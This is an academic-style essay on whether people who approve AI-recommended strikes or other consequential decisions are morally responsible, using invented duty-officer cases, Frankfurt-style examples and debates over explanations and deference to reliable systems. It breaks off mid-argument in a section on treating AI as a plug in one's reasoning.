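# Moral responsibility and agent-regret when people approve lethal or irreversible decisions recommended by AI

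## The person who approves a machine's recommendation

Armed forces, hospitals and other institutions use software that recommends actions to a person, the approver, without whose consent they don't happen. The software may propose bombing a building or ending a patient's life support. Some of the approved actions kill people, and some of those turn out to be mistakes. This raises three questions. Is the approver morally responsible for the result when someone or something else worked out the choice? Which regret fits the approver's position: the regret that anyone may feel at a death, or what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret, which a person can feel only towards their own actions? And what would the approver need, beyond a button marked "approve", for the arrangement to count as human control? These questions have gained practical weight in the 2026 war in Iran, where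 AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### Originating, ratifying and supervising

An officer can originate, ratify or supervise a targeting decision. She originates it if she reads the reports, lists the sites that might matter, compares them and settles on one, because the options and the choice among them are both her work. She ratifies it if she agrees to a finished proposal. She supervises if a system is already going ahead and she watches it with the power to stop it. Ratifying and supervising are easy to confuse, but if the officer does nothing, a supervised act goes ahead and one that needs ratification does not.

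Some cases are mixed. Software may offer three ranked courses of action, in which case the officer really does choose, but among options she did not frame. Human choices also always contribute to a machine's proposal. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such software into stages. People first decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack. They then choose a method for sorting potential targets into or out of that class, and the features the method will use. Only then does a person or program place a particular building or person in the class. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that designers and developers make some of these choices long before a system reaches the field. The approver is usually one of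 the last people involved, and she will never meet many of the others.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe how people came to approve machines' recommendations. Automation with fixed rules moved people from operating machines to supervising them. Machines that analyse data then became advisers, while people kept the final authority. For high-risk work, Liu and Xu recommend that AI serve only as a support tool and that humans make the final decision, which puts a person in the role of approver.

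Military writers describe a person's position by reference to "the loop", the cycle in which someone or something finds, selects and strikes a target. The US definitions come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023; a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets the definitions out as follows:

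- With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile belongs here: a person identifies the target and the missile steers itself to it.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets itself, but an operator monitors it and can halt the engagement. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone in this way.
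- With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Just Security gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar emitters.

Whether an operator is in the loop depends on how a force runs a system as well as on what the system can do. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final call before an Altius strikes, which puts that operator in the loop. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to show that the same equipment can be a decision aid in one configuration and an autonomous weapon in another.

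The US definition of "in the loop" requires that an operator selected the target but doesn't specify how the operator chose it. An officer who spent two days comparing sites and an officer who accepted a program's nomination after a few seconds would both seem to qualify.

### What the software shows its user

A decision-support system is software that informs or proposes and leaves the final decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun list three things such a system can do: describe, by filtering information and flagging what seems relevant; predict, for example where enemy troops will move; and recommend, by presenting a best course of action or nominating targets. A system may do one or all of these. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes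 the output and acts on it.

A system that recommends typically shows its user some mixture of a proposal, a score and some of the evidence. Wolf gives the example of a system that, according to press reports, rated most residents of a territory from 1 to 100 and proposed as a target anyone above a chosen threshold. People choose the threshold, and a lower one produces more proposals and, ordinarily, more mistaken ones. A rating of 87 may only indicate how closely a person or building resembles earlier targets, rather than an 87 per cent chance that the proposal is right.

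Even a program with a good record can produce a list with many errors when real targets are rare. Suppose it screens 1,000 buildings, of which 40 are military. It correctly flags 36 of those and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 civilian ones. That is only one civilian building in twenty, but more than half of the 84 buildings on its list are civilian. An approver who sees one proposal at a time won't know this unless somebody has told her.

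The evidence on the user's screen is also a selection, because software organises and filters it. A program that ranks targets influences which ones get her attention at all. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the human into "a passive approver of system recommendations".

### The senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and a domestic accident can show how they differ. A seven-year-old girl kicks a football through the neighbour's greenhouse while her father is standing next to her. He had set up the goal facing the other way and was paying attention, but he could not have stopped the shot.

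The girl is causally responsible because her kick broke the glass, but that settles little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that a young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult who meets them may still have an excuse. Someone who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch, with no reason to expect one, has caused it but may not be to blame.

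A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame because of a fault in what they did or failed to do. In the greenhouse case nobody is blameworthy, because the girl is too young and the father was careful. If he had put the goal in front of the glass, he would have been at fault even though he never touched the ball.

The father still has to speak to the neighbour when she comes to the door. He owes her an explanation, an apology and probably some help with the broken glass, and "it was only a child" would be a poor reply. He is answerable, meaning that it is proper to ask him to account for what happened, whether or not he was at fault. Trystan Goetze discusses parents in much the same terms in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, arguing that we expect a parent to apologise and put things right, though we would not blame them as we would if they had done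 the harm directly. Goetze calls this "taking responsibility".

Whether the father is legally liable for the damage depends on where he lives. The law may make parents pay for damage their children cause regardless of fault, or only when they supervised badly. Liability without fault also exists elsewhere in the law. Goetze gives the example of makers of hazardous materials, who can be liable for the harm their products cause even if they technically did nothing wrong.

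A further sense, role responsibility, covers the duties that come with a position. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist whose job includes checking that the laboratory is properly sealed and that her glass tubes have no cracks. People often become blameworthy for harm they never intended by neglecting such duties. Military approvers have duties of this kind under the law. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, part of international humanitarian law (the law that governs how wars are fought), requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They keep this duty when they use software to inform the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stated in its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General that humans must determine the lawfulness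 of the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out, and that they remain accountable for those determinations.

### The control condition and the epistemic condition

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action, and so open to praise or blame, when they meet two conditions. The control condition requires that they had suitable control over the action. The epistemic condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and its possible consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) frames these conditions as questions about whether the person was acting freely and whether they were aware of what they were doing.

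A person clearly lacks control when they are pushed, or when they act with a gun to their head. Beyond such cases, philosophers disagree about what control requires. Many have thought that a responsible person must have been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with the story of Jones, who does something for his own reasons while a second man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he shows signs of hesitating. Black never has to step in. Jones seems responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise. Critics have questioned whether the story removes all of Jones's alternatives.

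*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concludes that losing control of a process one has started does not remove responsibility for it. The chapter describes a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, has one at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She has no control at the moment of the collision, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knowingly took the risk. One could also say that she did have control earlier, when she decided to drive.

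The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the epistemic condition with the case of John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. To deserve blame, John might have to be aware of four things: what he is doing (starting the treadmill with Mary on it), its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the fact that he has an alternative. Philosophers dispute whether each is necessary, and for consequences, they commonly require only that John could reasonably have foreseen them. If he took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens or disappears if his ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he ignored a sign above the button explaining what it did.

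Sometimes a harm seems to call for someone to bear responsibility, but nobody meets the conditions for bearing it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### The duty officer

An invented case can show how these terms apply. A duty officer is working the night shift in a military operations centre when a decision-support system proposes striking a building that it classifies as a weapons store. Her screen shows the building on a map, a confidence score of 87 out of 100, and buttons to approve or reject the proposal. She approves it. An aircraft destroys the building and kills nine people, all of whom turn out to be civilians. The officer did not pick the building, set the threshold for proposals or release the bomb. She did not want to harm civilians, and she believed that the target was lawful.

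*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* contains a similar story, in which a soldier far from the war zone orders a drone to fire on a man it has wrongly identified as a terror suspect. A manufacturing defect caused that mistake. The four variants here leave the cause of the software's error open and vary the officer's situation. The building, the score and the nine deaths are the same in all four. In the first three, the military's files also contain a photograph taken that morning of children in the yard.

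The unhurried officer has forty minutes to decide. She can open the images and reports behind the proposal, call an analyst, and reject the target without penalty. She looks at the map and the score, then approves the target without opening the images or reports.

The rushed officer has eight seconds before the proposal lapses and the next one appears. She can see the map and the score but can't access the file. She can reject the proposal, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to reject this building rather than any other.

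In the third variant, the officer's commander has switched the system to a mode in which a strike goes ahead after sixty seconds, without her approval, unless someone interrupts it. She is monitoring six of these countdowns at once. She could stop this one, but she lets it run. Unlike the other three officers, who are in the loop, she is on the loop.

The unlucky officer has the same forty minutes, access and freedom as the unhurried one, and she uses them to read the whole file and question the analyst. The evidence supports the proposal, and any careful officer would have approved it. No photograph of children exists, because the building was a weapons store until the previous evening, when its owners emptied it and two families moved in after dark.

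## Whether approving a choice makes it one's own

### The argument from origination

All four duty officers met the building as a finished proposal. Software had searched the data, compared the candidates and put this one on the screen. That suggests a defence of the officer:

1. A person is fully responsible for a choice only if they originated it.
2. The approver did not originate the choice she approved.
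3. She is therefore at most partly responsible for it.

The first premise assumes that a choice belongs to whoever did the thinking behind it. In the preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, independent researcher Walton (2026) illustrates this with a recruiter who works from a ranked shortlist. The firm trained its ranking system on old hiring records to predict which applicants would become what it calls "high performers". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off. But she has never considered whether those records are a good guide to merit. Walton concludes that she controlled the decision without authoring it, and that blaming her comes close to scapegoating.

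Older cases, in which people approved proposals from other people rather than from software, can test whether approving a choice makes it one's own. When a detective wants to search a house, he gathers evidence and applies for a warrant, which a judge must sign. If the application gives no grounds for a search and the judge signs anyway, she can't defend herself by pointing out that the search was the detective's idea. Her signature is required so that someone other than the detective decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, quote US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1948 that "a neutral and detached magistrate" must draw the inferences from the evidence, not the officer pursuing the crime.

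The judge's case also shows that "the choice" is ambiguous. The detective chose which house to propose, and the judge chose to permit the search. Likewise, the software selected the building, but the approval was the officer's own act. Premise 2 is true of the selection but false of the approval, so the argument can't show that she is less than fully responsible for approving.

A commander who approves a staff plan is in a similar position. Her staff may spend a week working out how to cross a river, and she may take an hour to agree. If the crossing was plainly reckless, their week of work doesn't excuse her. She also shaped the plan before anyone wrote it by telling the staff what to achieve and how many losses she would accept, whereas the duty officer gave the software no such instructions.

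Suppose a hospital board advises a surgeon to remove a patient's left kidney, but the scan in front of her shows the tumour in the right one. If she removes the left, the board's advice doesn't excuse her. If instead a pathologist had mislabelled a sample and she had no way of knowing, most of the blame would go to the pathologist, though she would still be the one who operated.

These cases count heavily against premise 1. They also cast doubt on the word "partly" in the conclusion, since responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully responsible for the wreck. Similarly, the software's designers may bear a lot of responsibility, but that doesn't necessarily make the officer less responsible.

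But the judge, the commander and the surgeon can all find out the reasons behind the proposal and question the people who made it. Of the two officers, only the one who isn't rushed can do something similar.

### Control without origination

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that a kind of control can make a choice a person's own even if they did not originate it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds. Someone has regulative control if they could have chosen and done otherwise. They have guidance control if the act comes from their own "mechanism", the process that led them to act, and that mechanism responds to reasons. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. People make a mechanism their own while growing up, as they come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly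 praise or blame them for the results.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what responding to reasons involves. It has two parts:

- Receptivity. Keep the person's way of deciding fixed and vary the circumstances. In a range of scenarios where there is sufficient reason to act differently, the person must recognise that reason, and the pattern must make sense. Someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket would presumably recognise a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy. If they would then fail to see the problem with $6 million, something has gone wrong with their receptivity.
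- Reactivity. In at least one such scenario, the person must recognise the reason and act differently because of it.

Guidance control requires a person to recognise some moral reasons. It doesn't depend on who thought of the options, so a judge can have guidance control over signing a warrant that a detective drafted.

Fischer's claim that regulative control is unnecessary draws on cases like Frankfurt's story of Jones and Black, in which Black would have made Jones act if Jones had hesitated. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, first describes two men who are threatened. One panics, forgets what he had already decided and does as he is told. The other had already decided, for his own reasons, to do what the threat demands, and he acts on that decision, although the threat would have moved him otherwise. Neither could have resisted, but Frankfurt excuses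 only the first, because he holds that a lack of alternatives excuses someone only if it explains what they did.

The unhurried officer can take the place of Jones. Suppose her commander is secretly watching her screen and would do whatever it took to make her approve if she showed any sign of refusing. She shows none, glances at the map and the score, and approves without ever learning that he was there. She could not have refused, but she seems exactly as responsible as she would have been without him. It would be different if she had known about him and had approved only because resistance was hopeless. An approver who says afterwards that nobody would have let her refuse has an excuse only if that is why she approved.

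Some philosophers reply that Jones still has a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given or withheld that sign. Fischer answers that if an agent is not responsible because he has no alternatives, it is hard to see how he could become responsible just because he might have blushed involuntarily and so triggered an intervention. Critics complain that Fischer has simply stipulated which alternatives count, and he concedes that he is relying partly on intuition here.

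An approver may also have regulative control without guidance control. A "reject" button gives the rushed officer regulative control, because she could have pressed it. It is much less clear that she had guidance control. In eight seconds, her way of deciding could respond only to what was on the screen. A score of 12 might have led her to reject the building, but the photograph of the children could not, because she had no access to it.

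Todd and Tognazzini describe a case with the same structure. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see yours that way. He appears to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, since he responds to a wide and mostly sensible range of reasons, yet it seems unfair to blame him. Todd and Tognazzini suggest repairing the account by requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against the act. The rushed officer also fails this requirement, but because of her working conditions rather than her psychology.

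She does know, however, that she can't check anything. This gives her a reason to object to approving any building on these terms, although it gives her no information about this one. So she may be responsible for going along with the arrangement even if she lacked control over this particular mistake.

The unhurried officer took in just as little of the photograph, but she could have looked further and chose not to. The unlucky officer had guidance control over her approval in every respect, but Fischer and Ravizza add conditions for control over consequences. As Porter (2021) explains in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, it must be reasonable to expect the harm to follow, and the harm must occur primarily because of what the agent did. Nobody could reasonably have expected two families to move in overnight. On this account, the unlucky officer controlled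 the destruction of the building but not the killing of civilians.

### Pressing the button and delegating the task

Other arguments for human responsibility require less of the person. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues from the fact that somebody has to start the machine. He imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person presses a button at the start of each production cycle and robots do the rest. He holds the person responsible for a car made in an ordinary cycle. In another cycle, a part is missing and the robots improvise a substitute, so the car departs from its design. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for any resulting harm, because they could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. But he denies that the robots made a decision, since they executed a program and would have done nothing if nobody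 had pressed the button.

Calderonio applies this to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander could choose whether to activate it and could foresee that such a weapon might make errors. Calderonio argues that pressing the button contains "the last relevant will" that contributed to the harm, which makes the commander open to blame.

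In one respect the argument fits the duty officer better than the factory worker. The worker presses the button before the robots improvise, whereas the officer approves after the software has made its proposal, so she can see some of what she is about to start. But the argument doesn't distinguish between the unhurried, rushed and unlucky officers, since all three pressed the same button. It doesn't easily cover the officer who watched the countdowns, because she pressed nothing. It may also assign responsibility to the wrong person, because if a pilot released the bomb, the last will involved was his. Calderonio gives a good reason for refusing to pass responsibility to the software, but he doesn't show how much of it belongs to whoever pressed the button.

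Porter argues from delegation instead. Her subject is autonomous systems, which take over tasks that would require a person to make decisions. Her argument can be put in three steps:

1. People who hand such a task to a system give up control over it, and some knowledge of what will happen.
2. Like the driver who knew she might have a seizure at the wheel, they can't excuse themselves by a loss of control or knowledge that they knowingly accepted.
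3. The consequences of the system's behaviour are therefore attributable to those who decided to delegate, as if they had acted personally.

Porter considers the users who deploy the AI system, the regulators who approve it and the developers who build it. She distinguishes attributing a harm to these people from blaming them for it. They deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

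Calderonio doubts that "delegation" is the right word, because a human delegate accepts a task and takes responsibility for it, and a program can do neither. Porter answers this kind of worry by arguing that people can hand over a decision-making function even to something mindless, but on either view the responsibility stays with humans.

In the duty officer's case, who delegated the task matters more. Her superiors decided that software should search for targets, and they placed her between the software and the aircraft as a check. Porter's argument therefore applies more directly to them than to her. She becomes a delegator only if she stops checking, as the unhurried officer did when she relied on a score instead of making her own assessment.

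*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a related conclusion from the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision. The book's conclusion depends on whether the person who adopts a recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex". If they adopted it without judgement, whoever is answerable for the recommendation is also answerable for the decision. This seems best read as making more people answerable without releasing the approver. Otherwise, she could escape responsibility by deliberately not examining the recommendation.

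### Reasoning inside a frame the machine built

The argument that approvers are responsible has assumed that they can access the reasons that matter. Davidovic (2026) challenges this assumption in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. She considers agents built on large language models that gather and combine battlefield data. She grants that a person may still make the final decision about each target, but claims that by then the agent has already settled the questions that determine the outcome.

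She traces this to four features. First, the agent can take initiative without going back to the operator, either by sending another sensor to look or by proceeding at lower confidence because it has a record of tree shade altering a vehicle's colour. Second, it interprets what it is told. A commander might say that a hostage is probably in one of several trucks, and the agent works out which details in the video would count as evidence. Third, it breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as events change. Fourth, its memory of earlier engagements affects which threats it ranks highly, so it may treat two situations differently even though they look the same to the operator.

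Davidovic compares the person at the end of this process to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. Davidovic says that what the officer included and left out would explain the mistake, while the prosecutor's filing of the papers would explain very little. She proposes, as a minimum standard for human judgment in warfare, that the process and content of that judgment must help explain why the outcome occurred. In her view, someone who merely reasons over data that an agent selected does not meet this standard.

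Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with the kind of system this argument concerns. Her main illustration is Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and managing a battle, but she notes that there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. However, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which she quotes, calls for agents in battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

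Simpler software can also influence an approver's thinking. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system redirects their attention and alters their confidence. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish people who form a judgment alongside a system from people who form it through the system. A radiologist who examines a mammogram after software has flagged it can still form her own view of the image. A surgeon who uses an augmented-reality overlay to see a patient's internal structures could not make the same judgment without it. An officer who knows a building only from a map marker and a score is closer to the surgeon.

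One objection to Davidovic is that human staffs filter information too. The commander at the river saw only the crossings that her staff thought worth showing her, yet people still think she exercised judgment. Part of the reply is that she could question her staff. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that managers who delegate to people rely on shared training and conversation. They can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. An AI agent may well answer the same question fluently, but the conversation isn't guaranteed to change how it behaves. The other part of the reply is that when a staff officer leaves something out, a human judgment still explains the result, even though it isn't the commander's.

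The prosecutor's case is also less clear than Davidovic makes it. If prosecutors ought to ask about alibis and this one didn't, her failure also explains the charge. The same is true of the unhurried officer. The data explain why the software proposed this building rather than the one next door, but the building was bombed partly because she didn't look in the military's files, which contained a photograph of children. That explanation doesn't apply to the rushed officer, because she had only eight seconds, and one would have to ask who set that limit.

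Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where the approver can't look beyond what the system presents to her, and having time and access won't always mean that she can. Suppose the software had left the photograph out of the material attached to the proposal. An officer could then read everything she was given and still miss the children. She would have to suspect that something was missing, then call the analyst and ask what else there was.

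### When a yes is a judgment

Baum and Laux call a required approval a "gate", "however routine" it is. The label is useful for classifying systems, but it shows only that the approval was causally necessary, which is also true of the electricity supply.

Fischer and Ravizza's account suggests testing whether an approval was also an exercise of judgment by asking whether the approver would have refused had the reasons been different. The test holds fixed how she actually decided, including the time she had, the screen she used and her habits, and changes the facts about the building, not merely the score. If she would have noticed the change and refused because of it, her judgment helps to explain the strike, as Davidovic's standard requires.

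The unlucky officer passes the test because, if the file had contained a photograph of children, she would have seen it and rejected the target. The unhurried and rushed officers fail on the actual facts. There were children in the yard and both officers approved the target. Deciding as they did, they would have missed the children every time. A single mistake would not be enough to fail, since a careful officer might study a photograph and still overlook a child in the shadows.

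Failing the test doesn't settle whether someone is to blame. The unhurried officer is at fault for not exercising judgment when there was time to, whereas the rushed officer had little chance to exercise any. For the officer watching six countdowns, the question is whether she would have interrupted this one if something had been wrong with it, and that may depend on which of the six she happened to be looking at.

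Counting refusals is also not enough to apply the test. In the study by de Figueiredo and colleagues, US judges eventually approved 98 per cent of warrant applications, but the police might mostly bring good applications, which a careful judge would approve. The review times are more troubling. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds. After accounting for length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges probably did not read many of the warrants carefully or in full, and a judge who doesn't read an application can't respond to its flaws.

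The test also doesn't check whether a person has questioned the criteria behind a recommendation. Walton's recruiter might reject any candidate whose references turned out to be forged, and so pass the test, without ever asking whether "high performer" was the right thing to predict. An officer could likewise refuse every building with children in the yard and never ask why the software treats a certain pattern of deliveries as a sign of a weapons store. Passing the test makes the approval a person's own, but it doesn't mean she set the criteria.

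### What stays with the approver

A person who is asked to approve an AI's recommendation has one decision left to make, which is whether the act should go ahead given the reasons she has or could get. She is still responsible for examining those reasons and for refusing if they are inadequate. If she is in no position to judge, she should say so.

Designers decide what the software looks for and what it puts on the screen. Commanders set the threshold for proposals, the time for each decision and, in the case of the six countdowns, whether a strike needs approval. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls this upstream stage "arguably the most consequential point of human intervention", because people decide then how much risk is acceptable. Baum and colleagues argue that those who set an AI agent's terms in advance should answer for the results even if they were not at fault,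 since they had the opportunity to take precautions. They are discussing agents that act without case-by-case approval, but a commander who sets the threshold for an approver has that opportunity too.

The less judgment an approver can exercise, the more the decision belongs to the people who set up the process. The unlucky officer could examine the building thoroughly, so the decision to strike it was largely hers, although others had chosen the criteria. The rushed officer could examine almost nothing. The person who gave her eight seconds for each proposal had in effect decided that the military would bomb buildings that no person had checked.

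## What an approver has to know

More time would help the rushed officer only if she could use it to learn something. Suppose she had forty minutes, but the software was a neural network whose workings nobody could follow. She could study the building but not find out why the software had proposed it. Some philosophers think that a person who accepts a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it often can't be responsible for the result. Others think that a good track record is enough, as it seems to be when a doctor relies on a laboratory test.

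### The argument for explanations

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that approvers often need explanations. They use "responsibility" to mean being open to praise or blame.

They begin by claiming that when a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be someone the victim can properly blame, because the prospect of blame makes people take care and because victims have an interest in justice. Their example is April, a Black woman whom a hiring program ranks last, perhaps because of her race and gender. If nobody is responsible, April is in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster. Yet many people helped set up the program, and it seems she should be able to demand an apology from somebody.

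Baum, Mantel and colleagues then argue that this often has to be a person who decides the individual case. The developers may have tested the program carefully, and the company may have chosen one that an independent body had certified, yet even the least biased program anyone could build might treat a few people unfairly. In that case, the developers and the company may have done nothing wrong. A human who sees each recommendation and decides whether to follow it is a better candidate for responsibility. Baum, Mantel and colleagues allow exceptions where the stakes are low or where there is no time to hand over control, as in some emergencies with self-driving cars, but not for lethal autonomous weapons, because the stakes are too high.

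The next step in the argument uses the epistemic condition. Suppose someone flips a switch and, through a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Her act can be described as turning on a light or as electrocuting her neighbour, but she is responsible only under the first description because she did not know that the second applied. Now suppose that Herbert, a human resources manager, makes the final decision about April and rejects her on the program's advice, with good grounds for thinking the program is unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.

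An explanation could show Herbert that the program had marked April down for her race, and he would then know that following its advice meant discriminating against her. Even a list of indirect signs of her race, such as her college and postcode, might make him suspicious enough to check how the program had rated similar candidates. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that the person in the loop often needs an explanation to be responsible for the decision.

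The duty officer likewise knows that she is approving a strike on a building, and may or may not be able to know that she is approving the killing of civilians. She could learn this from an explanation of the software's proposal, but she could also learn it from the photograph of the children, which doesn't explain the software at all. The argument therefore shows only that she needs access to the facts that make the strike wrong. The software's reasons are one way to learn those facts, and an important one when the mistake lies in the reasons themselves.

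### When the approver disagrees with the software

Baum, Mantel and colleagues also consider what happens when Herbert and the program disagree. Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The program ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. His reasons are good, but not strong enough for him to dismiss the program's ranking. The program may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a tendency for people with April's combination of qualifications to leave soon for better jobs. Without an explanation, he can't tell which. Whether he keeps her or drops her, his choice is arbitrary, and he can't steer it towards his goal of finding the best candidate. On this account, he is not directly responsible for it.

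Keeping a human in the loop creates a dilemma if the program doesn't explain its recommendations. A recommendation is pointless when it matches the human's own judgment, and when it doesn't, the human can't decide well enough to be responsible.

If an officer and a program assess a building separately and both identify it as a weapons store, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, and a commander might reasonably want both before bombing it. But the officer would have to form her view before seeing the program's score.

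The second half also leaves Herbert with more responsibility than the argument suggests. He could interview April again or ask a colleague. If he rejects her without doing either, he knows that he can't tell whether the rejection is fair. He can be responsible for rejecting her in that knowledge, even if he doesn't know that he is discriminating.

Explanations would help an approver, and Baum, Mantel and colleagues favour those that give reasons by showing which information counted for or against a recommendation, and how strongly. The approver can then work out whether she disputes the facts or how strongly they support the recommendation. Suppose the software recommended a building as a target because lorries arrive there every night. An officer who knows the district might accept that the lorries come but point out that bakeries also take deliveries at night.

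Explanations of the form "the result would have been different if..." are less useful for judging a program's reasons. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert is told that the program would have recommended April if her mother hadn't. He still doesn't know whether the program counted the bribe against April's integrity or merely gave her no credit for the degree, and he might agree with one and not the other.

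### Relying on a record

A doctor who acts on a blood test may know little about how the laboratory's machine works. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that belief in the output of an opaque medical algorithm can be justified in a similar way, by evidence from outside the algorithm that it is reliable. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) list four sources of such evidence for computer simulations: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

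In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) sets out an argument for replacing your own judgment with an AI system's verdict when the system reliably outperforms you. The argument is that this makes you most likely to be right, because mixing in your own reasons would only lower your accuracy.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who defers to a program. He suspects that a tumour is malignant, but the program, which has a better record than his, gives a high probability that it is benign, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist may have been reasonable to believe the program, but it is less clear that he was reasonable to skip the biopsy, since a small chance of cancer can be worth checking. Durán and Jongsma draw the same distinction,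 arguing that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result but can't by itself justify acting on it. The gap between justified belief and justified action is wider for the duty officer, because evidence that justifies believing a building is a weapons store may not justify destroying it.

Lange himself rejects complete deference. He proposes that people defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four things is true:

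- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

The last condition would cover the photograph of the children. If the officer knew that the software last received images yesterday and that the photograph dates from this morning, she would have good reason to set the proposal aside. She would need to know what data the software had received and when, but not how it produced the proposal. So even an approver who relies on a record has to know something about both the system and the case.

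Records also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a diagnostic program that has correctly learned to expect serious cancers in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep overestimating the severity of cancers there, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. War probably makes this problem worse, because enemies who work out what behavior gets them bombed have a strong reason to change it.

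Some records are also hard to establish. Baum, Mantel and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement between a person and a program, but note that it may be difficult to tell whether a company really hired the best applicant. A laboratory can repeat a blood test, but it may be much harder to find out what was in a building after an aircraft has destroyed it. A force that doesn't try will have a record of the strikes it carried out, but not of whether it identified the targets correctly.

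The biggest difference between the doctor and the officer, though, is that the officer's job is to catch the software's mistakes case by case, while nobody asks the doctor to do that for the laboratory. The officer can't use the software's record to identify which proposals are mistaken, because the record gives the same figure for every building. If nine proposals in ten have been right, her superiors could have known that before they assigned her to review them. She contributes something only if she can distinguish the mistaken proposals from the correct ones, and for that she needs reasons or evidence about the particular building.

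### AI as a plug in a person's own reasoning

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina describes AI as a kind of plug that people insert into their own reasoning. A person who uses one hands over part of her thinking, but the decision is still hers. Babushkina asks what such a person has to do to decide responsibly.

In her main example, you are deciding whether to adopt an animal that you can't see. You will take it home to your family if it is a dog. Your only information is the output of a program that analyses a photograph and gives a percentage for "dog". The program has a high success rate. You don't know that every picture of a wolf used to build it had snow in the background, and that it identifies wolves by the snow. It could easily classify a wolf on grass as a dog.

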